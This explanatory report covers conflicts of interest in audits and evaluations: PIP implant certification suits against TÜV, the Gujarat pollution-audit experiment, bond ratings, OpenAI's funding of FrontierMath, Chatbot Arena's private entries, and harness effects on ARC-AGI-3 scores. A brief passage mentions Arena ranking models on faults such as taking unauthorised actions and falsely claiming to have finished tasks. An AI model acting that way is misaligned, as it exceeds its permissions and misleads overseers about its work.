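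Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had PIP implants fitted in 2008 and removed after the discovery. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV for €40,000, according to the press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). In February 2017 the court ruled in her case that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a maker's business records, but must take every step needed to do its job if there are signs that a device may break the rules. Henderson Chambers' *Defective medical devices* (2017) adds that the court saw the certifier's role as protecting the device's users, but left national courts to decide whether those users could claim damages.

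The ruling gave TÜV a good argument that it had no duty to compare gel purchases with the number of implants unless it already had a warning. But the clearest warning was in those same purchases. Taken literally, the ruling would let a certifier use its failure to look as an excuse for missing a problem.

In a second case, the Aix appeal court got around this in February 2021. TÜV's auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit, and they had examined PIP's purchasing department at audits from November 2004 onward. The judges therefore held that the auditors should have noticed "the obvious discrepancy", as DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) quotes the ruling. The discrepancy should have led to a surprise visit, which would have exposed the fraud because the staff hid the gel only when they expected auditors. TÜV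 could also have asked Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) described its decision as the first by an appeal court to hold TÜV liable over PIP. The Paris appeal court also found against TÜV in May 2021. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that TÜV's side complained that the Paris decision contradicted both the European ruling and a recent Versailles appeal court ruling.

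The Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault in May 2023. TÜV had argued that the comparison was far harder than it sounded, because auditors would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, count only the implants that used it, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. That argument is reasonable for an ordinary year but much weaker for 2004, when there were no orders to count. Old stock could still have been an innocent explanation, but an auditor could have asked to see it.

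The Cour de cassation overturned the award of damages and sent that part of the case to the appeal court in Lyon. The Aix judges had made TÜV liable for implants dating back to April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the first audit that should have caught it took place in November 2004. The Cour de cassation returned to the subject in 2024. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, it holds a certifier liable if the certifier should have carried out an inspection that could have revealed the defect.

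In the latest ruling, on 29 January 2026, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay final compensation of between €6,000 and €47,000 to each of 371 women, most of them British, the Spanish news agency EFE reported. French courts had until then granted only advances. The women's lawyer expects more such decisions over the next two years. The threat of damages gives a certifier a financial reason to be strict even when the maker pays its fees, but it may not influence the people planning an audit if damages take 16 years to arrive.

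### Dependence or a narrow job

An inspector can fail because it depends on its client, or because nobody asked it to check what mattered. The second cause explains the failure at PIP at least as much as the first.

If the French state had chosen and paid TÜV but given it the same instructions, PIP's staff would still have known when the auditors were coming and hidden the gel. Suppose instead that PIP had kept paying, but TÜV had to arrive unannounced and send a few implants to a laboratory each year. The laboratory would probably have found the wrong gel quickly, and TÜV would have had to ignore the result to let PIP keep its certificate.

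TÜV's financial dependence on PIP may still have played a part. Auditors who go through a client's purchases and don't ask about a missing ingredient may be careless, or they may not want to upset a longstanding customer. The Cour de cassation blamed TÜV for a lack of vigilance, not for favouring a client, and its judgment contains no evidence that the auditors knew about the gel. Independence from PIP didn't guarantee quick discovery either, since the French medicines agency, a public body, found the gel more than seven years after PIP began using it.

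European certifiers have since made unannounced audits, but TÜV-Verband, the association of German TÜV companies, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that a planned European reform would largely abolish these audits. The association's members earn money from audits, so they have their own reasons to object, but the PIP case supports their objection.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The auditors in Gujarat had to measure the pollution itself, so they did not fail because their job was too narrow. Since 1996 the state's High Court has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hires an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, takes samples of waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

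On paper, the scheme had strong safeguards. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm had to stop auditing a plant after three years. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

Regulators, auditors and plants nevertheless all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable, and low prices may explain why. Both auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed what they had paid reported an average of 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors could not have taken all the samples they reported.

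To find out what the plants emitted, the researchers hired engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants again at the same outlets. For particles in boiler smoke, 73% of the readings reported by auditors whom the plants chose and paid were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, compared with 59% for the colleges.

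The colleges' readings did not bunch just below the limit as the auditors' had. They would have if plants had really kept their emissions there to save money on cleaning beyond what the law requires. The colleges also found more plants with very low emissions than the auditors had reported. Apparently some auditors gave even clean plants an invented figure just below the limit, because making up a number cost less than taking a measurement.

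Across all the pollutants, 56% of the colleges' readings were within the limits, compared with about 85% of the auditors'. The researchers used this gap of 29 percentage points to measure false reports of compliance.

### The four changes

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, during the 2009 and 2010 audits. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

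Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could no longer choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. Auditors also could no longer win new business through a reputation for leniency, at least among these plants.

Auditors earned a flat rate from a central pool, whether the plant passed or failed. In the first year the rate was 45,000 rupees per audit, nearly double the usual price, to cover the cost of taking samples and leave a small profit.

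The engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew that their readings might be checked, but not where or when. In the first year the researchers announced no penalty for inaccurate readings, though auditors may have expected to be dropped from the scheme for them.

In the second year, the researchers began to pay for accuracy. For each pollutant they took the gap between the auditor's reading and the college's, and divided it by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings so that different pollutants were on the same scale. They averaged these gaps separately for water (W) and air (A), and scored each auditor by

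D = (W + A) ÷ 2.

An auditor whose results matched the colleges' exactly scored zero. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
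| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new rules. Auditors had previously reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations too low on average, and the new rules cut that error by nearly 70%. Auditors probably still invented some readings, since they reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the colleges did.

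Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the change in reporting can't be explained just by the new scheme attracting more honest auditors. Most of these auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution and had chosen not to report it.

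Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, according to a separate survey about six months after the last audits. For a standard measure of organic matter in waste water, a change of that size is about 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading was 191 and the legal limit was 30, so a typical plant could make a large improvement and still break the law.

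The share of readings within the limits rose by 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely high readings at plants under the old rules also raised the estimate. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11, though they had evidence that the extreme readings were real.

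### A package, not a test of payment

The new rules introduced random auditors, pooled payment and possible repeat measurements at the same time, then added accuracy bonuses a year later for every plant under them. The experiment therefore cannot show what changing the source of payment would have done alone. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and the researchers doubted that some of the changes would work without the others. A plant that no longer pays the official fee can still offer a bribe. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor may gain more from a reputation for leniency than it risks from repeat measurements.

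The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules fell gradually during the first year, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. When the bonuses began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the plants under the old rules. The timing suggests that the bonuses made auditors more accurate, but something else could have changed at the same time.

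Repeat measurements alone may also have made auditors' reports more accurate. Late in the second year, the colleges began remeasuring plants that were still under the old rules, which those plants' auditors had not expected. Auditors with a recently remeasured client then reported more accurately at other plants under the old rules, even though those plants still chose and paid them. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

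Anyone copying the scheme, as some people now propose for evaluators of AI systems, would also have to find the money. The researchers raised it themselves, so the experiment did not test whether plants would accept a compulsory fee. The experiment lasted only two years, which gave plants and auditors little time to find ways around the scheme. Auditors arranged their visits in advance under both sets of rules, so a plant could burn less fuel that day, much as PIP's employees could hide their gel.

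### When the rating agencies changed who paid

The history of credit ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid for these grades, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) studies the four years when Moody's charged issuers and S&P did not.

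The researchers compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. Bond quality and the state of the economy should affect both agencies' ratings, so this comparison removes most of their influence. When investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave lower ratings. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, as measured by higher expected fees or weaker credit.

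Higher ratings are not necessarily worse, although the pattern fits the view that issuers were buying leniency. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined how well ratings predicted defaults and found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely than those paid by investors. It interpreted the higher ratings as better informed. An issuer might, for example, share more information with an agency it has hired.

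Both findings can be true if payment by issuers brought agencies better information and also made them more lenient with their most valuable clients. In Gujarat, a college could find out whether an auditor's figure was too low by measuring again within days. Researchers checking a bond rating have to wait years to see who defaults, and even a bond that was repaid may have been riskier than its rating suggested.

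## FrontierMath: a mathematics benchmark paid for by OpenAI

In December 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. Unlike the colleges that rechecked Gujarat's pollution audits, outsiders could not repeat the test, which OpenAI had run itself. OpenAI had also paid for the problems, owned them and could see the solutions, but few people knew this until a contributor complained a month later.

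### The problems and their answer key

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark on 8 November 2024 for Epoch AI, a research institute that measures progress in AI. More than 60 mathematicians helped create hundreds of new, unpublished problems, which typically take specialists hours or days to solve. One sample problem is to find a polynomial of degree 19 with particular properties. A computer can mark the answers because each is an exact number or other mathematical object, and the designers estimated the chance of guessing one correctly at below 1%. None of the six leading models they tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

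The problems had to stay secret because developers train their models on vast amounts of text, and a model may memorize problems that appear in it. A developer that has the problems and answers can train a model on them or on close imitations. Even without doing so, it can test many versions of a model and announce the one that scores best.

If ten versions of a model would each solve 10% of such problems on average, luck would move each score on a set of 180 problems by a couple of points, and the best would typically score about 13%. Picking the best-scoring version therefore adds only a few points, but a model that had memorised the answers could score 100% and still be poor at mathematics.

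### How the funding came out

The November paper did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A new version of the paper, released the same day, included thanks to OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". Readers could not tell from this that OpenAI had commissioned the problems or had access to them.

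In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that Epoch had not told the mathematicians about OpenAI's involvement, even after 20 December. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch would use them. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open, "particularly with the mathematicians creating the problems".

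The dispute soon reached the press. Meyer (2025), *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, calling the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". He wanted OpenAI to say whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. Within days Epoch published a fuller account of the deal.

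### What the agreement allowed

Most of the terms below come from that account, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Besiroglu disclosed the promise about training in his reply on LessWrong.

| Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Ownership | OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned |
| Access in December 2024 | OpenAI could see every problem and solution |
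| Testing | Epoch may test any model on the problems and publish the results |
| Sharing | Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or answers to anyone else |
| Naming the funder in public | Epoch needed OpenAI's permission |
| Telling contributors | Epoch could say that an AI company was paying, and often did not |
| Training | OpenAI promised verbally not to train on the material |

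Before the November launch, Epoch asked OpenAI for permission to name it as the funder, and OpenAI gave it shortly before announcing o3. For six weeks after the launch, readers saw every model fail a test that looked independent. OpenAI decided when they would learn who had paid for it, and they learned on the day OpenAI reported a good score.

In its first apology, Epoch put much of the blame on the contract. But the contract would have let Epoch tell every mathematician that an AI company was the sponsor, without naming it. A contributor who knew this could have asked who would see the problems, or declined to write any. Epoch later conceded that it should have told contributors more systematically.

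A written promise about training would have been easier to enforce than a verbal one, but no easier to monitor, because Epoch could not inspect OpenAI's training data.

### The holdout set

A holdout set is a group of test questions kept from the developer so that someone else can use them to check the model's score. If a model solves 25% of the problems its developer has but only 5% of equally hard holdout problems, the developer's access probably raised its score on the first group.

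In his January reply, Besiroglu said that OpenAI had access to much of FrontierMath except for an "unseen-by-OpenAI hold-out set" that allowed Epoch to verify results. But on 19 January bruce, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum who compiled the public statements, noted that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, had described the set as still in development. Epoch confirmed in its clarification that it was still "finalizing" the 50 problems.

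The set would also not be entirely unseen, because OpenAI was to receive the wording of all 50 problems, though not the solutions. It could in principle have hired mathematicians to solve them.

Besiroglu may have been describing a plan carelessly, but the mistake mattered because some readers thought the holdout was a safeguard already in place. The Decoder reported that Epoch had kept a separate set of problems private, though the same article quoted Glazer saying Epoch was still developing one. According to the benchmark's conflict-of-interest statement, the 50 withheld solutions belong to a version released in 2025. OpenAI's 25% score came from an earlier version with 180 problems, and OpenAI had the solutions to all of them.

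### Epoch's test of the released o3

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later Epoch published its own result, about 10%, as Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported.

The released product was probably not the model OpenAI tested in December. The ARC Prize Foundation found that the released o3 did significantly worse than the December preview on its separate reasoning test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. OpenAI had also given the preview a great deal of computing time. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said in December that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Candid.Technology. BusinessGhana pointed out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score, but the headlines gave the higher one.

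Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used a better harness, the software that supplies a model's instructions, tools and memory during a test. Epoch was not involved in OpenAI's runs, so this was only a guess. The problem set had also changed, from the 180 problems OpenAI used to 290.

The change of problems probably cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If o3 had solved the same 45 and failed every problem that Epoch added, it would still have scored about 15%. Epoch had also removed ten problems from the private set to publish as samples. Even if all ten were among the 45, the score would have been 12%.

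Epoch's figure was more useful to a customer because it described a product the customer could buy. But it neither confirmed nor refuted the December claim, since Epoch had tested a different model under different conditions.

### Whether OpenAI trained on the problems

An OpenAI employee had answered the accusation by 24 January, in statements that bruce collected. The employee said the company had not trained on FrontierMath, on anything derived from or inspired by it, or on data aimed at it. The employee also said that OpenAI had downloaded the problems "*long* after the training data was frozen" and had looked at o3's results only after choosing which version to announce.

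The denial, if true, rules out memorised answers, training on close imitations of the problems, and choosing the version of the model that happened to score best. It is also specific enough for a colleague to contradict, so it deserves more weight than a general assurance. No evidence against it has come out. But in January 2025, an outsider could not check the denial against OpenAI's records or test the model that had produced the score.

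Glazer believed that the score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it, but said Epoch "can't vouch for them" before an independent evaluation, AiNews reported. His point about incentives is weak, because OpenAI used the score to launch a product. Outsiders would soon test the company's later models on the same problems, which is a better reason to believe it. Developers' own scores have also been fairly accurate on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, where Epoch AI found most of them close to its own measurements.

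The economist Paul Romer was less forgiving. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he describes a company that secretly paid for a test, got privileged access in return and then assessed itself.

Later models provide some indirect evidence. OpenAI commissioned 50 harder problems, called Tier 4, and the original 300 became Tiers 1–3. Epoch published two of the Tier 4 problems as samples and gave OpenAI 28 others with their solutions. It withheld the remaining 20 problems and their solutions, a stricter holdout than the first one. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares how GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2026, did on the shared and withheld problems.

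| GPT-5.4 Pro | Solutions available to OpenAI | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

The two differences point in opposite directions, and Epoch found neither statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them in the held-out set.

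A holdout set this small can reveal only a large advantage. Tiers 1–3 have 53 held-out problems, so a model that solves about half the test would have to score roughly 15 points lower on them than on the rest before chance became an unlikely explanation. If OpenAI's access raised its model's score by five points, this comparison probably wouldn't show it.

OpenAI's access did not keep it ahead either. In June 2026 Epoch tested Claude Fable 5, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, on a corrected version of Tier 4. The model solved 88% of the problems, against about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported in *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. This suggests that a developer could do very well without the solutions.

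OpenAI probably told the truth about o3, but the critics were right that it gave readers no way to check this in December 2024, and readers who didn't know about the funding had no particular reason to doubt the score. The later results made OpenAI's account more plausible, but they came from other models, so they cannot verify o3's 25% score.

### Why Epoch took the money

Epoch defends the arrangement by saying that a test like this is expensive. It writes that it approached several potential funders before it partnered with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid only for a pilot. If no foundation or government would pay for the full version, it might not have existed without OpenAI, and the public would have known less about how quickly AI was improving at mathematics.

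That is a good argument for accepting OpenAI's money, but it does not justify the secrecy. OpenAI could have paid for the problems and let Epoch name it as the funder from the start. Exclusive access is harder to separate from the funding, because OpenAI might not have paid as much, or at all, without it. A developer that holds the problems can test its unfinished models whenever it likes, while its rivals have to wait for Epoch to test theirs.

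Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. In its later reports on FrontierMath, Epoch states who paid and, in some cases, how many solutions OpenAI has.

In July 2025 another developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, paid Epoch to test its model Grok 4 and provided computing credits. Epoch also disclosed this payment, signed no confidentiality agreement and published a Tier 4 score of 2%. Technical failures affected eight of the 48 problems and probably lowered the score, since Epoch generally marked those answers wrong. Even so, a sponsor that controlled publication would probably not have released that figure.

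### Errors in 42% of the problems

Many of the problems were wrong, but the argument over access distracted from this more ordinary fault. At the launch, Besiroglu and colleagues had a random sample reviewed a second time and estimated that about one problem in 20 needed correction. In January 2026 Epoch fixed two Tier 4 problems, one with a faulty marking program and the other with a mistake in the question. On 11 May it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*.

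Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a new version, released on 12 June 2026, that corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Those were 42% of the original 350 problems, more than eight times the first estimate.

Secrecy probably delayed the discovery of the errors. People who try the questions in a public test can report mistakes, but few could see these questions, and Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else. The errors also complicate the question of access, because when the recorded answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly loses a point and a model that has memorised the recorded answer gains one. Scores on the old and corrected versions are therefore not directly comparable.

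### Astra's near-perfect score

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra and reported a score of 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4. This tier has 43 problems, two of them public, so the score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98% and says that Astra "saturates" the test, meaning that a better model could score almost no higher.

Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain this result. Epoch had withheld 20 of the original Tier 4 problems and later removed seven from the whole tier. Even if all seven came from the withheld group, 13 would remain, and Astra missed at most one of them. This assumes that Epoch has not since given them to OpenAI. OpenAI also could not have marked those answers without Epoch's help. Epoch had earlier graded the answers when OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent on FrontierMath.

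The competitors' results in OpenAI's announcement were less stable. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post. Astra's mathematics score never changed, but the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within hours and was 83% the next day. On 41 problems, those scores represent 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. Astra was ahead in every version. OpenAI said it had made corrections so that the figures would be its best estimates, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points.

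*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026, so there is no answer key for a sponsor to obtain in advance. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Astra solved two of the 68 (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem.

When Epoch AI publishes a proof, readers can check it in Lean without trusting Epoch or the model's developer. The benchmark gradually loses its protection against memorized answers as mathematicians and AI systems solve the problems, because later models may train on the published proofs. Epoch lists 17 of the problems as already solved, but all the solutions came after the latest published training cutoff of any model it had tested by 29 October 2026.

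## AI leaderboards: private test entries and developer-designed settings

Chatbot Arena has no answer key, so a developer cannot get the answers in advance, as OpenAI could with FrontierMath. Visitors to the website type in a request, read replies from two AI models whose names they can't see, and vote for the better reply or call a tie. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023, and a company called Arena, formerly LMArena, now runs it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic routinely cite its rankings when they launch models.

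A developer can raise its score on a leaderboard by privately entering many versions of its model and publishing only the best one. On other tests, it can raise its score by choosing the software in which its model runs.

### From votes to scores

The share of votes a model wins is a poor measure of its quality, because a model that meets weak opponents wins more often. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also serves to rank players in sports and video games. It gives every AI model a score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. On the chess-style scale that the Arena uses, the chance that A beats B is

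1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400)).

A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes, and a 20-point lead about 53%. Two models' scores can be compared even if the models never faced each other, as long as they have opponents in common. But the method assumes that each score comes from a fair sample of the model's battles, the site's term for paired comparisons.

### Private entries before Llama 4

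Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena had broken this assumption. They combined records of about two million battles and audited 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They began the study after noticing that a Cohere model seemed to appear in too few battles.

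"The Leaderboard Illusion" draws partly on about 5,800 battles (head-to-head model comparisons) collected from LMArena in early 2025, including anonymous models' answers about their own identity. The paper counts 27 private entries from Meta in the month before Meta released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Another 16 Meta entries were on a separate leaderboard for questions about images. A model can be wrong about who made it, so the counts are uncertain. But LMArena did not dispute the 27 when it listed the paper's errors, and it confirmed that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release. A company could see the scores of its private entries and leave any of them unpublished.

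In early April 2025 Maverick, one of Meta's new models, reached second place on the leaderboard. Users were confused because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. According to a press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the version Meta entered was apparently "optimized for conversationality" and slightly different from the one it gave users. More votes could not have corrected this, because people were not voting on the version that users got.

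### Who gets the users' requests

Each battle also gives the developers real requests from users, which they can train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in 34% of all battles, while no model from the small company Reka ever exceeded 3.3%. The researchers also found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing without notice to their developers, although the official list of retired models had 47.

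To test whether Arena data helps, researchers trained a model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the Arena, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore can't show how many points the data would add on the real leaderboard, though Singh and colleagues note that the two rankings correlate at 98.6%. Another dispute was mostly about what counts as an open model. LMArena said that open models made up 40.9% of the Arena, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. But the paper's low figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%, close to LMArena's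 figure.

LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for, and that Cohere had tested nine since January 2025. Singh and colleagues saw no private entries from academic laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew about the option. Both accounts could be true, since the option could be open to everyone but help only the developers who knew about it. LMArena promised to state explicitly that all developers may test several versions.

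### What the best of 27 entries gains by luck

Suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions of a model. Each score will differ a little from the true value because it depends on which visitors voted. If these errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the 27 scores will be, on average, about two standard deviations above the true value. With a standard deviation of 10 points, publishing only that score would overstate the model's true value by about 20 points.

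| Equally good entries | Expected unearned points in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

An error of 10 points is realistic for an early score. Singh and colleagues entered the same small model twice without telling the Arena. The entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of about 21 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is a little over 10 points. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins overlap and the difference was therefore ordinary noise, but a company that can pick the higher score benefits from that noise.

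The paper's own simulation is less helpful. In one place it gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and in another about 50 points from twenty. LMArena complained that the spread behind the numbers was arbitrary. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies an error of about five points. This is close to the calculation above after allowing for the larger number of votes, since the error against evenly matched opponents should be roughly 10 points with 1,200 votes and about six with 3,000.

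Assuming that all 27 versions are equally good gives the worst case. Developers often finish with several candidates that do well at different tasks, and some are better than others. If the true differences between versions are as large as the errors in their scores, the top scorer of the 27 is expected to score about 28 points above the average version, and half of that lead is real. The Decoder quotes LMArena's defence that helping models suit millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing".

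Private testing is legitimate product development if the company releases the winning version and its public score comes from new votes, because luck in the old votes doesn't affect the new score. If it publishes the score it used to pick the winner, it is reporting selectively, like the drug companies that left failed trials out of the journals.

### The new rules

In its reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until that model had 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's rules dated 30 April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), go further and make any score based on pre-release votes preliminary until "enough" fresh votes arrive. A developer that wants an early score must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if it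 turns out to differ. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

The rule on identical models directly addresses the Maverick problem. How well the fresh votes remove the effect of luck depends on what Arena does with the old ones, which the rules don't specify. If Arena adds 2,000 fresh votes to 1,000 old ones, a third of the 20 points gained by luck remains, or about seven points.

Arena did not adopt the two strictest proposals from Singh and colleagues, which were to set a fixed limit on private entries (they suggested three at a time) and to publish every score permanently. Developers may still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw any version. They also receive the conversations from these tests, so a company with many entries gets more training data. The April rules let a developer choose the system prompt, the standing instructions its model receives.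 A later version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omits that permission.

### Arena's customers

Arena, formerly LMArena, sells evaluations to companies that it ranks. It launched the service, AI Evaluations, in September 2025 for AI developers and other businesses. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use Arena's evaluations. TNW's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that annualised revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so the income may not recur.

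The rest of Arena's money has come from investors. It raised $100 million in May 2025, $150 million in January 2026 and, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, another $200 million in October.

A company that pays Arena for evaluations can't buy visitors' votes as easily as a factory might get a lenient reading from a pollution auditor it pays. Arena promises to treat all models alike regardless of its commercial interests, and it publishes its ranking code and some of its data. But it still decides how often each model appears, when to retire it and how many private entries to accept. No public evidence shows that buying evaluations has raised a company's rank, but outsiders have only a fraction of the data and might not be able to tell.

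Arena has also begun to rank models on alignment, which here covers faults such as taking unauthorised actions and falsely claiming to have finished a task. OpenAI's models lead the preliminary list. In a statement published in Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*, Arena says the world needs a neutral third party to measure alignment and that it is taking on that role.

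### One model, two harnesses

A model's score can also depend on its harness, the software around it during a test. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Scores are based on how many actions a model needs compared with people. In mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blames the foundation's harness for the model's low score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again. When the record of play grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and replace a long record with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction. In OpenAI's own test with both features on, the model's score on the public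 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways on unpublished games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% on the Standard harness, where the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. On the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's context management, the best score was 99.9%, and the run cost less ($18,817 against $26,098). The 99.9% is the best result from six levels of reasoning effort, but luck matters little here because the other five scored between 96.7% and 98.6%. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored higher on the Provider Adapter harness than it did with maximum effort on the Standard harness.

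| Model | Standard harness | Other harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games, run by OpenAI) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% (claimed by Strands Agents) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% (run by ARC Prize) |

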